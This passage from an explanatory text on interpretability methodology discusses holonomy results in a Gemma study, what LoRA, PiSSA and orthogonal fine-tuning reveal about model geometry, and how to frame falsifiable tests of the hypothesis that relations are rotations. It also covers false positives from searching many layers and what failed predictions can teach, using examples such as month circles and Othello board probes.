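The cause of the difference is much less clear. The active planes used the most strongly active suitable pair, so they differ from the controls in strength as well as in the number of active features. The control planes also contain one active feature, so they aren't free of meaning. To compare planes at equal strength, Richards had to move the centres of the loops away from the model's real hidden states, typically by more than ten times the loop's radius. The procedure for carrying directions around the loop also stretched and sheared them. In a later check, one measure of this distortion accounted for about 40% of the variation in the difference between the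 two types of plane.

The experiment covers one layer of one small model and doesn't test whether holonomy affects the model's answers. Preregistration prevents choosing the analysis to suit the result, but it doesn't fix flaws in the design of the comparison. Richards therefore claims only that this prediction failed, not that meaning reduces holonomy.

### Fine-tuning methods as evidence

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, seems to offer a quick way to test theories of geometry. The popular method LoRA keeps a weight matrix W fixed and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. Orthogonal fine-tuning instead trains a rotation R and replaces W with RW. The reasoning is that if one of these restrictions works well with few trainable numbers, it probably matches the structure of the model.

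Some results fit this reading. The PiSSA paper reports that Gemma-7B scored 77.7% on school mathematics problems when fine-tuned with PiSSA, a variant of LoRA that starts from the largest singular values of W, and 74.5% with ordinary LoRA using the same number of trainable parameters. Orthogonal methods have done well at adapting image generators without destroying what they had already learned.

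Low-rank and orthogonal fine-tuning restrict changes to the weights, not relation operators, and neither requires subject-object pairs. A successful rank-8 update suggests that the new task required little change, not that the original weight matrix has low rank. Orthogonal fine-tuning multiplies a weight matrix W by an orthogonal matrix R. Because R preserves lengths, RW has the same singular values as W. If the fine-tuning succeeds, those singular values were probably worth keeping, but they need not be close to equal.

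A method can also perform better because its parameters are easier to optimise. PiSSA's advantage might come from a better starting point. Comparing it with other structured starting points and repeating comparisons with a different optimiser would help to separate the explanations. Many published comparisons also use different tasks and settings for each method.

Researchers could get more direct evidence by fine-tuning a model on an invented grammatical ending for some nouns, then testing it on other nouns. They would compare a rotation and a low-rank map that act on the noun's hidden state and have the same number of trainable parameters. The result would show which operator the model can learn to use, but not which one it used before fine-tuning.

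### What to state before the test

The claim that some relations are rotations is almost impossible to refute, because an untested relation might always be one. Lee and colleagues identify the same problem in the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks represent features as directions in their vector spaces. The circular representations of weekdays and months are counterexamples to the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all features, but no counterexample to the weak form is possible because it covers only some. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings, not a universal law.

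Lee and colleagues argue that a claim becomes testable only once it specifies the model, the location in the model, the feature and the dataset. They also note that several well-known theoretical results about linear representations apply only to the last layer, although researchers cite them in support of claims about middle layers. A theory of relations needs further details, because it concerns two vectors and a map between them. A test of the rotation hypothesis might specify the following:

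| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Relation | Present to past tense, for 3,000 English verbs |
| Model and layers | Both verb forms at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, in matching sentences |
| Inner product | The ordinary dot product, after normalisation |
| Rival forms | A shift, and a linear map that regularisation pulls towards the identity |
| Null result that would count against it | The rotation predicts new verbs no better than the unchanged vector or a rotation fitted to shuffled pairs |
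| Defeat by a rival | The rotation's error on new verbs is at least 10% higher than the linear map's |

Searching for the best layer can produce false positives. Testing 47 relations at all 28 layers of GPT-J means running 1,316 tests. If no relation were a rotation and each test had a 5% chance of a false positive, about 66 tests would still appear to succeed. To reduce this risk, a researcher can choose the layer using some of the verbs and run the final test on the rest.

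The shuffled pairs should differ from the real ones only in the relation, unlike Kobrosly's scrambled controls, which also changed the word order. A null result counts against a theory only if the test could have detected the predicted effect, so the plan should also include the sample size.

### What a failed prediction can teach

If a prediction follows from stated premises and fails, at least one of those premises is false for the model being tested, which tells researchers where to look. The theory of month circles is based on word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, so it has trouble with "May", which is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" was a month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer. The theory therefore leaves out context, and explaining how the layers use context is a more precise problem than explaining why the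 circle is imperfect.

A reversal can be more informative than no difference. If the two types of plane in the Gemma study had shown equal holonomy, the measure might have been insensitive to how the planes were built. Because they differed, Richards can propose specific follow-ups, such as comparing the strongest active pair with another active pair, or matching the planes for stretching and shearing.

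A failed test can also mean that researchers have described the feature wrongly. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62% to 75% of the time, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. Linear probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but it encoded each piece as the current player's or the opponent's rather than as black or white.

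A defender of rotations could similarly respond to a failed test by changing the layer, the subspace or the definition of the relation. This is legitimate if the revised hypothesis is then tested on new words or a new model. But fitting the same data that prompted the revision is no evidence for the theory, because with enough revisions some version will fit.
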